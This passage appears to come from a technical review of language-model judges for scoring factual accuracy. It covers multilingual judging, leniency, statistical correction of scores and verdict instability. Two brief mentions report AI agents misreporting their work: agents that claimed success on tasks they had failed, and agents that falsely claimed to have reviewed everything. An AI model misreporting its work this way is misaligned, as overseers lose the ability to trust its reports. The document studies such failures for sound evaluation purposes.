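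Chataigner and colleagues suggest that weaker local articles caused the drop. They may well be right, but with local evidence the judge also had to read languages other than English, unlike in the other two set-ups. When Mistral split the biographies into claims, it often translated them into English without being asked. Much of the "local" column therefore probably comes from checking English claims against foreign-language evidence, which is the third set-up. The judge wasn't fully reliable in English either. When it checked English Wikipedia summaries against themselves, it typically gave them 90 to 100%, although every claim was in the evidence.

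### Finding the cause of a low score

A tester can look for the cause of a low score by changing one part of the process at a time. In Shafayat and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5's Bengali biographies scored 12%, while GPT-4's scored 58% with the same translator, judge and evidence. GPT-3.5's low score was therefore mostly due to what it wrote, although garbled text is also harder to translate.

The researchers also tested the effect of the evidence separately, keeping the judge's language fixed. For 157 people with human-labelled biographies, they replaced the English Wikipedia article with one from another edition, translated into English. The judge's estimates were fairly close to the human scores with French, Spanish and German articles, and worse with Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic ones. The error grew as the articles got shorter. Combining articles from several European editions nearly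 eliminated the error, while combining those from the Asian editions left an error of about 20 points.

Thin evidence can lower a score even when the judge reads only English. This problem affects well-covered people too. The researchers picked 100 people with unusually long Korean articles, but those articles averaged only about 1,500 words in translation, compared with 5,100 for the English articles on the same people.

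Translation errors in the test can also look like a weakness of the subject model. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* found that ten small models were 19.8 points less accurate on multiple-choice questions in Hindi than in English. Professional translators had produced the questions, but reviewers found major defects in up to 10 of 24 Hindi and Chinese items, compared with 2 of 24 English ones. In some, fractions had turned into dates. The 19.8 points are therefore an upper limit on the accuracy lost because of the question's language.

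A judge's errors can shrink the measured gap between languages on one test and widen it on another. One study scored its multiple-choice questions by matching the chosen option letter, after first trying a multilingual judge, M-Prometheus-14B. The judge marked 66% of a sample of the answers correct, while human reviewers accepted only 38%. Using it would have reduced the gap between English and Hindi to 3.8 points. On free-text answers to questions about particular cultures, the same judge was too strict in some languages. Its acceptance rate matched that of human reviewers in English and Korean but was 11 points lower in Chinese and 14 points lower in Hindi, based on about 50 answers per language.

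### GPT-5.6 compared with people in three languages

The most direct way to measure a judge's own errors is to compare its labels with people's in each language. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) did this with a much newer judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The paper aimed to improve the factual accuracy of a small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, which wrote one-paragraph biographies of 50 people from FActScore. Luna split the biographies into claims and labelled each one correct, incorrect or uncertain. The paper mentions no evidence for the judge to read, so Luna presumably relied on memory.

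The human check covered eight randomly chosen biographies in each of three languages, English, German and Hindi. Two of the researchers, who could search the web, labelled every claim. They don't speak German or Hindi, so another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, translated the claims in those languages into English. The figures in brackets are Cohen's kappa.

| Language | Claims | Agreement between the two people | Agreement between judge and people |
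| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 109 | 88.1% (0.73) | 75.7% (0.53) |
| German | 71 | 88.7% (0.76) | 85.9% (0.72) |
| Hindi | 71 | 100% (1.00) | 83.1% (0.63) |

Surprisingly, the judge did worst in English. Part of the reason is that it can't agree with both people when they disagree. If it always sided with one of them on those claims, the published rates imply that it matched their shared verdict on about 79% of the remaining English claims, 90% of the German ones and 83% of the Hindi ones. English would still come last, but the sample is too small to establish a ranking. If the claims were independent, a gap as large as the one between English and German in the table would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Claims from the same biography aren't independent, so the gap is even less certain.

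The German and Hindi results are also weak evidence of how well the judge reads those languages. If Sol mistranslated a claim, the annotators checked the wrong statement. Sol and Luna are both GPT-5.6 models, so they might misread a Hindi phrase in the same way, and the annotators would then agree with a wrong verdict. To catch such errors, people who speak the languages would need to repeat the check on the original claims.

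Srey and colleagues call their check of the judge small-scale evidence, which seems right. It supports using the judge for rough comparisons, but some of the differences the judge had to measure were tiny. After training on Hindi statements, the small model's estimated precision rose from 27.5% to 32.9% in Hindi and from 41.3% to 42.3% in English. A judge that disagrees with people on about a fifth of the claims can still compare two versions of a model if its errors affect both equally, but that is a lot to assume when the difference is only one point.

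### Reading evidence and answering from memory

Language seems to matter less when the judge has evidence to read. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) tested three judges on 2,034 sentences from answers in five languages. The judges were Jev, a model that outputs only probabilities for the possible verdicts, and two ordinary language models, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1. Each judge read a sentence, the full answer and the retrieved passages, then decided whether the passages supported the sentence and whether the sentence was relevant to the question. The instructions were in English.

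The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good sentences a judge accepts and the share of bad ones it rejects. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | English | German | Spanish | French | Hindi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | 67.3 | 66.7 | 68.9 | 70.3 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.8 | 72.5 | 76.6 | 76.0 | 74.6 |
| GPT-6.1 | 72.1 | 73.1 | 73.3 | 73.9 | 75.1 |

All three judges did better in Hindi than in English. Each language has its own questions, and the English ones may be harder, so the gap probably doesn't mean the judges read Hindi better. The results give no sign that Hindi evidence is a problem for them. The task itself is still hard, and even GPT-6.1 gets about a quarter of the verdicts wrong by this measure.

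Liu and colleagues also had the judges mark answers to exam questions without giving them any evidence. The questions were the same in 23 languages, which makes this comparison better controlled. Balanced accuracy fell from 97.3% in English to 96.1% in Hindi for GPT-6.1, from 93.6% to 88.6% for Jev, and from 89.9% to 77.8% for Qwen. In Yoruba, a low-resource language, the three scored 93.1%, 74.9% and 68.8%.

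Most of Jev's extra errors in low-resource languages came from accepting wrong answers that it had rejected in English, while most of Qwen's came from rejecting right answers that it had accepted in English. A tester therefore can't correct for language by making every judge stricter.

Srey and colleagues found a similar weakness in smaller models, using true and false statements in eight languages. They scored each statement by how much more probable it was under the model after a prefix announcing a true statement than after one announcing a false statement. A randomly chosen true statement scored higher than a false one 78% of the time in English, 60% in Thai and 58% in Hindi, where chance is 50%. The statements were translations of each other, so the difference comes from how well the models can use their knowledge in each language, and possibly from translation errors.

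These results support giving a judge evidence when it works in a language it handles less well. They don't show that evidence solves the problem in Yoruba, because the test that used passages covered no low-resource languages.

### Using English labels in other languages

Human labels are scarce in most languages, so researchers have tried to calibrate a judge with English labels alone. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026), a language model answers a set of questions about each text on a scale of 1 to 10, such as whether the text is consistent with the evidence. The questions are in English and are the same for every language. A program averages the answers on each topic, and a small neural network turns the averages into a verdict. Only the network is trained on human labels, all of which are English.

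The judge was Qwen3-235B, and one of the two tests was the collection of answers and passages that Liu and colleagues later used. Balanced accuracy across German, French, Spanish and Hindi averaged 81.6% when a trained network combined the model's answers, 77.2% when the model combined them itself, and 76.7% when the model gave a verdict directly. Most of the gain therefore came from learning how human annotators had judged in English, which seems to carry over reasonably well to these four languages.

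The second test used summaries of BBC news articles in eight languages other than English. The average rose from 70.1% to 74.9%. Amharic improved from 54.7% to 64.7%, but Burmese fell from 70.2% to 67.7%. Sheth and colleagues suggest that the shared questions may not suit Burmese, or that the model has seen too little of it. Either way, a tester needs to label at least some examples in a new language before assuming that English calibration helps there.

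### Claims and evidence in different languages

Neither of the 2024 biography studies was designed to test the third set-up, and the more recent evidence on it is indirect. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* used a judge that compared answers with a reference, and some of the answers were in a different language from the question. On free-text answers, the judge agreed with people 91.5% of the time when the two languages matched and 84.5% when they didn't. This judge had references in two languages, so a judge with evidence in only one might do worse.

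The language of the instructions had a smaller effect. The study held each answer fixed and asked the model that wrote it, in six languages, whether the answer was true. The model's average ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones hardly changed, but individual verdicts could still vary greatly. The model gave one correct French answer a probability of nearly 1 with English or French instructions and less than 0.001 with Chinese or Hindi ones. Liu and colleagues found no clear benefit from translating the instructions for Jev, so keeping them in English for every language is a sensible default.

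Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, tested whether translating claims into English helps. Two small models judged 190 real-world claims in each of four languages. The evidence for each claim was a fact-checker's article from which GPT-4o-mini had removed any sentence that gave away the verdict.

| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
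| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.5% | 42.6% |

Translation helped both models, but it helped Llama far more than Qwen. Shah describes translating only the claims, so the judges may have compared English claims with Greek or Romanian articles. If so, the results suggest that a weak judge can do better with mixed languages than when both texts are in a language it handles badly.

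The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because none of the claims was true and fact-checkers had refuted most of them. The percentages are consistent with scoring all 190 claims, although the text describes scoring only the refuted ones. On the full set, a judge that always answered "refuted" would have scored 95% in English, 57% in German, 85% in Greek and 90% in Romanian. Translation may have helped the models understand the claims, or only made them more likely to reject any claim. A test that included true claims would distinguish between these explanations.

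Shah also corrupted the evidence by deleting sentences, swapping in unrelated ones, or changing details in the most relevant ones. Changing details reduced accuracy the most. With 70% of the affected sentences altered, Llama's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 16.8% in English and from 70.5% to 24.2% in German. Shah treats this as a lack of robustness, which it is if the aim is to find the truth. But an evidence-conditional judge should change its verdict when the evidence changes, so some of the lost accuracy may be correct behaviour. The study doesn't measure how much.

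For a person with a long English article, translating the biography into English is the best-tested of the three set-ups. If the only good article is in Ukrainian, the tester can translate that into English too, so the judge can work entirely in English and still use the article as its source. The tester should check a sample of both translations, since an error in either can change a verdict.

Such checks matter most in low-resource languages, which researchers rarely study. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-technology research, as of November 2025. Of 650 papers that mentioned language-model judges, 49 also mentioned multilingual or low-resource work, and only 33 of those used a model to evaluate outputs. Some of the 33 studied several well-resourced languages. Only six covered ten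 or more languages, and only one combined the verdicts of several judges.

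## Lenient judges and inflated scores

A judge is lenient if it accepts claims that careful people would reject under the same instructions. The instructions have to be the same because a generous rubric can also raise scores, even when the judge applies it correctly. Suppose the rubric lets a claim pass if the evidence supports most of it. A human checker and a judge should then both accept the claim that Mira Kovalenko died in Kyiv in 1998, even though the evidence gives only the year. If the rubric requires full support, a judge that accepts this claim is lenient.

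A vague rubric makes it hard to tell a strict judge from a lenient annotator. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) gave three judges the same prompt and asked whether YouTube videos supported the claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited them. The share of claims judged unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending on the judge. GPT-5.2 was the strictest, largely because it more readily labelled claims "overstated". In one sample of 102 claims, it rejected 12 that a human annotator had accepted. How much exaggeration to allow is a matter of judgement, so either a strict judge or a lenient annotator could explain those 12 disagreements.

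### How a judge's errors change the score

Apart from sampling error, a judge's score depends on three numbers. Let p be the true share of claims that the evidence supports, a the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, and b the share of unsupported claims that it accepts. The score is then

s = p·a + (1 − p)·b

The false acceptance rate is b, and the false rejection rate is 1 − a. If half of a weak model's claims are supported, a judge with a = 0.95 and b = 0.20 gives it a score of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 57.5%. The same judge gives a strong model with 90% of its claims supported a score of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 87.5%.

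| True share supported | Score from this judge | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 20.0% | +20.0 |
| 50% | 57.5% | +7.5 |
| 80% | 80.0% | 0 |
| 90% | 87.5% | −2.5 |
| 100% | 95.0% | −5.0 |

The weak model gains 7.5 points and the strong one loses 2.5, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 30. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by a − b, which is 0.75 here. The models keep their order as long as a and b are the same for both.

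The two kinds of error cancel out when p equals b ÷ (1 − a + b), which is 80% for this judge. The judge inflates scores when p is below that point and deflates them when p is above it. Leniency therefore distorts the scores of inaccurate biographies most. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT nearly doubled InstructGPT's score when judging from memory. A judge that inflated the scores of models from a few years ago could slightly deflate the scores of better models, even if its error rates stayed the same.

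### Correcting a score with human labels

If a and b are known, rearranging the formula recovers the true share:

p = (s − b) ÷ (a − b)

For the weak model, (0.575 − 0.20) ÷ 0.75 gives back 50%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. A tester runs the judge on all the claims to get s, then has people label a sample. The judge's acceptance rate on the claims that people marked supported estimates a, and its rate on the rest of the sample estimates b.

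This method still works if the labelled sample has a different share of supported claims from the biographies under test. Some other corrections don't, such as subtracting the difference between the judge's score and the human score on the sample. If the sample came from the weak model, that correction would take 7.5 points off the strong model's 87.5% and give 80%, when the true score is 90%.

The corrected score is less certain than it looks, because a and b are only estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give its approximate variance as

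[s(1 − s)/n + (1 − p)²·b(1 − b)/m₀ + p²·a(1 − a)/m₁] ÷ (a − b)²

where n is the number of claims the judge scored, m₀ the number of labelled unsupported claims, and m₁ the number of labelled supported ones. Suppose people label 100 of each and n is very large. The 95% margin of error is then about 6 points for the weak model and 5 for the strong one. Labelling 200 random claims and ignoring the judge altogether would give margins of about 7 and 4 points. The judge adds little for the weak model, and for the strong one the tester would do better without it. (Real margins are wider, because claims from one biography aren't independent.)

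Adding a current judge's verdicts to human labels often fails to improve on the labels alone, because the judge is not accurate enough. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None would have given a more precise estimate of how often one model wins than the same amount of human labelling used directly on the answers. Correcting GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts removed most of their bias, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. On AlpacaEval, another collection of answers, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the combination to be more precise than human labels alone. Checking a short claim against a passage is probably easier than predicting which answer people will like, so biography judges may do better too, but a tester would have to measure this.

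### When the correction fails

The formula divides by a − b, so a weak judge magnifies every error in the estimates. If a − b is 0.1, a mistake of 2 points in b can move the corrected score by nearly 20 points. A judge with a = b accepts supported and unsupported claims equally often, so its score contains no information about how many claims are supported.

The correction can also mislead when a tester measures a and b on one subject model and uses them for another. Suppose that 70% of the claims are supported for each of two models, and the judge accepts 95% of those (a = 0.95). One model writes more convincing inventions, so the judge accepts 40% of its unsupported claims (b = 0.40) but only 20% of the other's (b = 0.20). Their raw scores are 78.5% and 72.5%. Correcting both with b = 0.20 gives 78% and 70%, which widens the false gap from 6 points to 8.

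*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case in real data. On biology questions from the exam-style test MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. When Mistral Large judged their answers, a − b was only 0.09 for Gemma but 0.38 for Qwen.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True difference | +4.8 | |
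| Raw scores from the judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error more than twice as large. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval covers almost any outcome. PPI++ takes the average human label in a sample of each model's answers and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's score on all the answers and its score on the sample. If the judge is poor, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. Here, PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead.

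Fiedler recommends reporting a − b for each subject model, with an interval, before using a shared correction. Even then, the correction can still be wrong. On mathematics questions, the two models were nearly equal and the intervals for a − b showed no clear difference between them, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind. For biographies, it is safer to label some claims from every model in the comparison, although this gives up much of the saving that made a judge attractive.

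### Thirteen judges and 400 trivia questions

The best-known estimates of leniency come from *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024; revised 2025). Its judges are now old, but its design makes their errors unusually easy to see. Nine subject models, GPT-4 Turbo and eight versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, answered the same 400 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA. Eleven language models and two string-matching rules then judged each answer against a list of reference answers. "Exact match" requires the whole answer to equal a reference, and "contains" requires a reference to appear somewhere in the answer.

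The researchers chose trivia because people rarely disagree about it. Three annotators judged 1,200 answers and matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time on average, with a Scott's pi of 0.96. The instructions were also explicit. For example, "December" was wrong if the reference was "December 20", but correct extra detail was fine. With so little ambiguity, most disagreements between a judge and a person are the judge's mistakes.

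Only GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B came close to the human verdicts, with a Scott's pi of 0.87 or 0.88. Large differences between the other judges were hard to see from raw agreement alone. Llama 3 8B agreed with people on more than 80% of answers, but its Scott's pi was 0.59, and it gave the nine models an average score of 83%, compared with 70% from people.

To estimate leniency, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues assume that a judge reaches the correct verdict with probability Pc and otherwise guesses, accepting the answer with probability P+. These two parameters translate directly into the acceptance rates above:

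a = Pc + (1 − Pc)·P+

b = (1 − Pc)·P+

Subtracting b from a gives Pc, the factor by which the judge shrinks gaps. Substituting both into the break-even formula shows that the judge's errors cancel out when the true score equals P+. The table applies this to the published estimates. Its last two columns compare the average score the formula predicts with the one the judge gave.

| Judge | Pc | P+ | a | b | Predicted score | Actual score |
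| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 96% | 9% | 70% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 98% | 10% | 71% | 71% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 99% | 12% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 96% | 19% | 73% | 72% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.87 | 97% | 23% | 74% | 74% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 100% | 34% | 80% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 96% | 26% | 75% | 80% |
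| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 74% | 6% | 54% | 75% |

A P+ well above 0.5, which the paper treats as a sign of leniency, describes how a judge guesses but doesn't establish that the judge inflates scores. GPT-4 Turbo's P+ of 0.69 is almost the same as the average human score of 70%, so its errors should nearly cancel out, and they did. Llama 2 70B, with a P+ of 0.99, would inflate the score of almost any model.

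The formula fits most of these judges well but fails badly for JudgeLM, a model trained specifically to judge. A P+ of 0.19 should make it very strict, yet it scored eight of the nine models higher than people did. Either the estimate is wrong or a single pair of error rates can't describe this judge. The formula is also off by 9 to 13 points for the three weakest judges, which the table leaves out.

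Some judges failed very simple tests. When the answer was a word-for-word copy of a reference, several judges marked some copies as wrong. When the answer to every question was "Yes" or "Sure", some judges, including Llama 2 70B, accepted a significant number of these answers, although they nearly always rejected an answer that just repeated the question. The researchers suggest that a judge given an irrelevant answer may evaluate one of the references instead and find it correct.

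They also listed the references in three different orders and counted how often a judge gave the same verdict all three times. The larger judges were consistent, but the smaller ones, except Mistral 7B, were less so and tended to accept an answer if the matching reference came early in the list. For example, Llama 2 7B changed its verdict on whether Aberdeen is known as "Granite City" when only the order of the references changed.

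The "contains" rule ranked the models as well as any judge did. It scored them about 15 points too low on average, because it rejects correct answers that are worded differently. But it was too strict with every model, and its ranking swapped only two neighbours near the bottom of the human ranking. Its average rank correlation with people was 0.99, against 0.98 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.93 for Llama 3 70B, though with only nine models these differences mean little. Still, a simple rule whose bias is similar for every model can rank models as well as a judge that is right far more often about individual answers.

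### Why judges accept too much

Partial matches are the clearest cause. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues sorted Llama 2 7B's wrong answers by type. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of those that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were too vague. Llama 3 70B rejected just 23% of the vague answers. For example, one question asked for the five Tudor monarchs, and a vague answer gave "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without their numbers. A judge's value of b therefore depends on which mistakes the subject model makes. A biography that invents employers will get less undeserved credit than one that gets the employer right and adds a wrong job title.

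Plausible detail is harder to catch because the evidence may contain nothing that conflicts with it. In the audit of video citations, contradictions were less common than exaggerations and precise details missing from the video, such as an exact percentage. The judge has to detect that the evidence lacks the detail, and a specific claim can sound better researched than a vague one. *OSReward* (2026), a test of judges that decide whether an AI agent completed a task on a computer, found a related weakness. The judges relied far more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so they missed failures that the agent reported as successes. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and by about two to one for the strongest judges.

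When a reference or passage is missing or incomplete, the judge may accept a claim because it sounds plausible, or reject a correct answer because it includes facts that the reference omits.

Asking a judge how confident it is may not reveal its lenient verdicts. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models decide whether search results were relevant to a query. The models overrated results much more often than they underrated them, and in yes-or-no judgements their confidence was above 95% even when they were wrong.

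### Planting errors in correct answers

Researchers can test a factuality measure without labelling a model's output if they plant the errors themselves. *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2025) used 100 questions with paragraph-length answers, mostly from Wikipedia. A program paraphrased each answer and then produced four increasingly corrupted versions. In one answer about American independence, the first corruption changed the date of the Declaration from July 4 to August 5, 1776. In the last version, the colonies won independence from Spain instead of Britain.

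Six open-weight judges scored each answer as a whole. Two other methods split the answers into claims and compared them with the reference. One was the factual correctness measure from the RAGAS evaluation toolkit, using GPT-4o-mini. The other used an open-weight model to split the text and a small classifier to check the claims. A perfect measure would have a correlation close to −1 with the level of corruption.

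| Method | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau (order only) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judges scoring the whole answer | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| Claims checked by a classifier | −0.82 to −0.83 | −0.94 to −0.96 |
| RAGAS | −0.87 | −0.95 |

Average RAGAS scores fell from about 1 to 0.2, close to the share of facts the program had left intact (one fifth). The scores of Prometheus 2, a model trained for judging, changed much less. It scored correct answers too low and bad ones too high, as a judge with a small a − b would.

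The comparison isn't entirely even, because RAGAS used a different model from the judges. But Llama 3.3 70B's correlation was −0.74 when it scored whole answers and −0.83 when it only split them into claims. This is decent evidence for judging biographies claim by claim. The planted errors were mostly changes to details in the reference, though, which are easier to catch than additions the reference doesn't mention. Some changes also made an answer contradict itself, or left its main point intact.

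### A judge that was too strict

Judges don't always err towards acceptance. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o questions about Korean fire-safety law and had it grade its own answers against official replies from the National Fire Agency. Two of the researchers also rated the answers and agreed closely with each other (Cohen's kappa 0.88).

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
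| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. People considered 72.0% of the answers correct, so the judge accepted 85% of the correct answers (a = 61.2 ÷ 72.0) and about 3% of the incorrect ones (b = 0.9 ÷ 28.0). Its score of 62.1% was nearly 10 points too low. With these error rates, it would understate any true score above about 18%.

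Chae and colleagues found that the judge often rejected answers that were more specific than a short official reply, because it treated the reply as complete. It also rejected some correct answers that were less detailed than the reply. Part of the strictness may come from the rubric, which required an answer to be "sufficiently comprehensive" as well as correct. The human raters may have read that phrase more loosely. The judge also marked each answer as a whole, so one omission could cause an otherwise correct answer to be rejected. The few answers it wrongly accepted were mostly generic ones that left out something necessary, such as the Ministry of National Defense, so this judge too accepted some partial matches.

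### Measurements of current judges

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten recent models as judges, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The judges compared 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro with reference answers to very hard exam questions, and were right 96.5% of the time on average. The study defines leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong acceptances. A detailed prompt lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and changing the model shifted it by up to 56.1 points. Less reasoning made no difference to accuracy or leniency.

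These large shifts involve few verdicts, since an accuracy of 96.5% means only about 21 errors in 600. Turning 56% of those errors from wrong acceptances into wrong rejections would lower the score by roughly 4 points. The accuracy figure may also be too high, because the researchers counted a verdict as correct if at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort agreed on it. They resolved only the other 47 answers by hand, so a mistake that nearly all the judges shared would have counted as correct.

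The share of a judge's errors that are wrong acceptances also depends on how often the subject model is correct. A judge that wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect ones favours neither verdict, but if the model answers only 35% of questions correctly, 65% of the judge's errors will be acceptances. *SLMJury* (2026) reports 60 to 65% for its three best small judges and attributes this to a tendency to accept by default. That may be right, but the percentage alone can't establish it.

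The audit of video citations allows a direct estimate of a and b for three current judges, using one annotator's labels for 101 claims:

| Judge | Supported claims accepted (a) | Unsupported claims accepted (b) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 of 55 (91%) | 0 of 46 (0%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 50 of 55 (91%) | 1 of 46 (2%) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52 of 55 (95%) | 7 of 46 (15%) |

Grok 4.1 Fast is close to the lenient judge in the worked example, while the other two lean towards strictness. The zero for Gemini is uncertain. The annotator found no unsupported claims among the 50 that Gemini had accepted, but with so few, up to about 6% of its acceptances could still be wrong. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello picked the claims so that Gemini had accepted about half of them. It accepted a much larger share in the full data, so a 6% error rate among its acceptances would be enough to raise b to 20% or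 more.

Human labels can also make a judge look worse than it is. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), researchers planted false claims and counted a false alarm whenever a judge rejected an answer that had avoided them. People then reviewed 25 of these false alarms and confirmed none. In 22 cases the judge had caught a different error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear. A tester who estimated a from the original labels would have concluded that the judge was too strict, and the correction would have wrongly raised the subject model's score.

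## Judges that give the same claim different verdicts

A judge can accept the claim that Mira Kovalenko died in Kyiv in one run and reject it in the next, even with the same evidence and instructions. Consistency is how often a judge repeats its verdict when nothing relevant has changed. It is easy to measure because the tester doesn't need to know the right answers, but it doesn't show whether the judge is right.

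A judge that is stable under one kind of change may be unstable under another:

| What the tester changes | Why the verdict can change |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (the same prompt runs again) | The model picks words partly at random, and its calculations can differ slightly between runs. |
| The wording of the instructions | The judge may demand more evidence under one wording than under another that a person would read the same way. |
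| The order of the evidence | The judge may give some positions more weight, or overlook a passage. |
| Whether it judges claims singly or in batches | In a batch, the other claims and their verdicts become part of what the judge reads. |
| The version of the model | The developer has changed the model, sometimes under the same name. |
| The judge | Another model knows different things and requires a different amount of evidence. |

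Judging claims in batches saves money, but a judge that has just accepted five claims about Kovalenko may accept the sixth more readily. Judging a sample both individually and in batches can show whether the verdicts differ before anyone relies on batches.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses among possible next words. If a judge gives "True" a probability of 0.9 and "False" 0.1, it answers "False" in about one run in ten at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely word, so it answers "True" every time.

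Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the probabilities can still vary slightly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A busy server processes several requests together, and the mix of requests can affect that order. In some models, the mix can also affect which parts of the network process a word. If "True" and "False" are almost tied, a tiny difference can reverse the verdict. When a judge writes out its reasoning first, one changed word can also change the rest of the reasoning. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) treats these mechanisms as likely causes of the changes at temperature zero but does not isolate them.

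At temperature zero, a judge that gives "True" a probability of 0.51 will nearly always answer "True", so repeated runs won't show how close the decision was.

### How often verdicts change between identical runs

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* measured this directly for claim verification. A small Qwen model judged 293 claims twice, at temperature zero and with identical requests, and changed 20 verdicts (7%). In another pair of runs, with evidence from much larger collections, it changed 32. The overall score barely changed in that pair, because 11 claims went from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. But on one set of 93 claims, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 51.6%.

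The model ran on a local server, so requests from a cloud provider's other customers can't explain the changes. One possible cause is that the server had been reloading the model about a hundred times an hour. When two search methods sent the judge identical requests, its verdict was right for one method and wrong for the other on 5 of 245 claims with the reloads and on 1 of 248 without them. The cause remains uncertain. Two later runs agreed on all 293 claims but differed from an earlier run on 32. A tester who repeats a run immediately may therefore get identical verdicts, but different ones another day.

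Some judges are more consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 decided whether AI agents had admitted in their reports that a review was incomplete, failed to mention it, or falsely claimed full coverage. It judged each of 774 reports eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the reports. A single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Most disagreements were over whether an agent had failed to mention a gap or denied it.

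Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero, with the model version fixed. The judges compared or scored answers, which leaves more room for opinion than checking a claim. When comparing pairs of answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed as few as 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro about 5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. Gemini's changes occurred mostly in roughly an eighth of the comparisons, where any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The true rates may be higher, because the provider may have returned some stored verdicts instead of running the judge again.

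Published "flip rates" are hard to compare because researchers define them differently. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measures the share of runs that differ from the majority, while Ayyagari measures the share of pairs of runs that disagree. A claim accepted in nine runs out of ten has a flip rate of 10% by Yagubyan's definition and 20% by Ayyagari's, since 9 of the 45 pairs disagree.

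A judge can also contradict itself within a single reply. One claim in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted this, but its verdict was "supported". In a separate test of ten judges, eight gave a total of 27 verdicts that conflicted with their own ratings of the passages. In 19 of these cases, the ratings implied the right answer. A program can easily flag these replies for review.

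### Reworded instructions and reordered evidence

Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, gave judges 84 false health claims, each with the scientific study it misrepresented. Each judge ran three times with a short prompt and three times with a detailed one, at a temperature of 0.1. These are the results when the judges read the full study:

| Judge | Prompt | Verdicts of "incorrect" (the right answer) | Claims with the same verdict in all three runs |
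| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | short | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5 | detailed | 74.6% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | short | 39.7% | 81.0% |
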